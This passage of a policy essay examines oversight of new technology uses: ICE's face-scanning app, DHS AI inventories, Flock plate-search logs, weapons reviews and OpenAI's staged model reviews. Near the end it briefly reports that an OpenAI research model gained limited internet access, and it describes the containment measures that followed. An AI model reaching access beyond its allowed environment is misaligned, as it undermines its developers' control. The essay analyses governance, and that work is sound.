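*ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) described the next expansion in June 2026, a similar app that ICE planned to offer to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported that month that some local officers already had access to one. The privacy form gives September 24, 2025 as the local version's launch date. ICE's privacy office approved the form a day later, again relying on the same existing documents, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. The app thus moved from border officers to deportation officers and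 then to local police without its own published assessment at either step.

### What inventories show

An organization cannot review a use it does not know about. In June 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Facial Recognition Technology*, a survey of 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen had used face-recognition systems belonging to states, cities or companies, and 13 of the 14 did not track which ones their employees used. The exception was Immigration and Customs Enforcement. One agency first told the auditors that its employees used no such systems, then polled employees and learned that they had run more than a thousand searches.

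Federal agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses under a 2020 executive order that Congress later wrote into law. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that three years after the order, the GAO found most of the early inventories incomplete or inaccurate. Records that advocacy groups obtained in court show that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23, according to Lawfare. By February 2026 the GAO had found all the required information in the DHS inventory, but the entries reveal little about how well the enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*.

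That is real progress. The public learned from the department's own inventory that Mobile Fortify was in use while its safeguards were unfinished.

Its weak point is that the agency classifies its own uses. OMB presumes that many law enforcement and biometric uses are high-impact, but officials can decide that a particular one is not. DHS did this for 46 of its 205 active uses and accepted 51 others as high-impact. One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts information from records such as warrants for officers planning arrests. DHS reasoned that ELITE only supplies addresses and that nobody bases a decision mainly on its output. That may be formally true, but officers still go to the addresses ELITE finds.

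DHS published a revised inventory in July 2026, three months after OMB's deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the missing safeguards for high-impact uses. Other changes went the opposite way:

- CBP downgraded an identity app for travelers without giving a reason and erased the safeguards it had previously listed.
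- ICE relabeled a license-plate tool as a pilot, although it had been operating since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard entries as well.
- ICE disclosed that a translation tool used in immigration interviews had been running since June 2025. The earlier inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

DHS also retired ICE's "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely people were to disappear while their immigration cases were open. It is unclear whether DHS retired the tool because of the new requirements or because it didn't work.

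Mobile Fortify was still in use in June, at least two months after the deadline. If the newest public record was still accurate, ICE should have shut the app down by then under OMB's rule. ICE may have finished the work in time without publishing it, but nobody outside the government could tell.

### What search logs show

An inventory lists systems, so it can miss a new use of an existing one. A log of individual searches can reveal that use if it records the reason for each search.

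Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph the license plates of passing cars. Police departments that buy them can let other departments search their data, and officers enter a reason for each search. In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network* examined a log of these searches from the police in Danville, Illinois. It contained more than 4,000 searches that local and state police around the country had made for immigration enforcement or at the request of federal agencies. Officers had entered reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE". ICE had no contract with Flock at the time.

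Illinois law forbids sharing plate data for immigration enforcement, so Danville's cameras had been used for searches that the state had banned. The searches had appeared in the log for months, and there is little sign that anyone with the authority to stop them had been reading it. That August, an audit by the Illinois secretary of state found that Flock had also given CBP access to cameras in the state. The company acknowledged pilot programs with federal agencies and paused them.

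This is a much better outcome than most later reviews achieve, but it depended on candid officers who had no reason yet to hide why they were searching. Flock responded partly by blocking searches of Illinois data when the stated reason contained words such as "immigration". An officer can get around that by typing "investigation". A reviewer should therefore check a sample of searches against the case files, since the log will become less informative once officers know that somebody reads it.

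Some systems don't produce a log that the responsible agency sees. *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* (Kimery, 2026) describes an inspector general's audit of face scanning at American airports. The vendor could view and extract images of travelers' passports and driver's licenses without the Transportation Security Administration knowing. The auditors found this by examining what the vendor was able to do. Their finding doesn't show that anyone took the images, but the vendor's capabilities are the right thing to examine when there may be no record of what people did.

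### Findings that nobody has to act on

Inspectors general and the GAO have expert staff and see documents that journalists rarely get, but they can only recommend changes. In October 2026 DHS accepted six of the GAO's seven recommendations on ICE's body cameras. It rejected the seventh, which called for further controls such as automatic activation (Kimery 2026, *DHS rejects automatic activation of ICE body cameras despite GAO warning*). That recommendation was probably among the more important, because if an agent can choose not to record, later reviewers may have no footage to check.

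An agency may also comply with a review only for a while. ICE stopped buying records of Americans' phone locations in 2023, after an investigation by the inspector general and pressure from Congress. Senators had first asked for an investigation of such purchases in October 2020. By March 2026 ICE had resumed them, according to a letter in which Wyden (2026) and other members of Congress asked the inspector general to investigate again. A recommendation binds nobody after the officials who accepted it have left, so a practice that reviewers have stopped should need a new approval before it restarts.

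### Weapons reviews

The duty to review new weapons under Article 36 has the best timing of all these forms, because it applies while a state is still developing or buying the weapon. But according to the Red Cross guide of 2006, only a small number of states were known to have a procedure for this. Public counts since then have generally been about twenty or fewer, although more than 170 states have joined the protocol. Some of the others may conduct reviews in secret, and many buy their weapons from a country that has already reviewed them. But the seller's lawyers will have considered the seller's treaties and the way its own army fights, which may differ from the buyer's.

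The states that do review weapons seldom publish the results, so outsiders cannot say how often a review has blocked or changed a weapon, or whether armies repeat the review when they find a new use for old equipment. There may be good military reasons for this secrecy, but because of it there is almost no public evidence that weapons reviews work, even though they have the gravest subject of any form of review.

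### OpenAI's reviews between stages

AI companies review their own models. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group that reviewed gpt-oss examines reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether it is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* adds evidence from monitoring after release and from investigations of serious incidents. OpenAI also promised to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them if further training or new connections to other software raise the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Few of the government agencies above have such precise rules for when to repeat a review.

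In September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it announced that a model must now pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It also introduced safety cases as evidence.

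Reviewing a model before staff use makes sense, because employees may give it real work and access to the company's systems long before any customer sees it. But the new reviews would not have caught the September incident, because that model was still in research and the first review comes when a model leaves research. To address risks during research, OpenAI cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

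OpenAI sets the standard and judges its own models by it, as it did with gpt-oss. Its response to the incident suggests that it takes its reviews more seriously than ICE did. But OpenAI could still weaken the rule when a competitor is about to release a better model.

### Provisional approval

People who want a new use often object that review takes too long, and they are sometimes right. Dallas police could not have waited for a hearing, and AB 481 delays a harmless new use of a robot just as long as a lethal one. ICE also cited speed as its reason for Mobile Fortify, since agents in the field had limited information and had to search several separate systems. A full assessment lasting a year would have delayed whatever benefit the app gave them by a year.

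Provisional approval is the usual compromise. Someone in authority allows the use until a set date, when it must stop unless a fuller review has approved it. OMB's rule for high-impact AI worked much like this. Agencies could keep using their systems until April 3, 2026, and then had to comply or discontinue them. The history of Mobile Fortify under that rule shows several ways the compromise can fail.

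ICE would have had to declare its own app noncompliant and shut it down. An expiry date is much stronger if the use stops by default and someone outside the team has to renew it. CBP runs the matching service, for example, so it could have cut off ICE's access on April 3 until it received a finished assessment.

The rule also set a date but no limit on scale. At 380 scans a day, a 90-day approval would have covered about 34,000 scans, more than enough to test the app if agents had recorded how often matches were wrong. OMB requires pilots to be limited in scale and duration, and in return exempts them from the minimum safeguards. But ICE's license-plate tool became a pilot again about ten months after it went into operation. No agency should be able to make a system provisional again after its provisional period ends.

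The privacy approval for the local police app also expires after three years, or earlier if the collection or use of personal data changes. Three years is too long for an app that a thousand agencies might adopt, and early expiry depends on somebody in one of those agencies noticing a change and reporting it to ICE.

Even a well-designed provisional approval is unsuitable for uses that can't be undone after it expires, such as killing a person with a robot or releasing an open-weight model for download. Those uses need a full review first, except in an emergency like the one in Dallas. Face scans can be only partly undone. ICE could stop scanning at any time, but CBP would keep the pictures for 15 years, so a provisional approval should also have required CBP to delete them if the app failed its review.

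Most new uses are easier to reverse. For three months, the hospital could let nurses on one ward ask the note-summarizing model which patients to see first, provided that each nurse wrote down their own order before looking at the model's. A doctor from another ward could then compare both lists with what happened to the patients. If nobody made that comparison, the hospital would stop using the model to rank patients.
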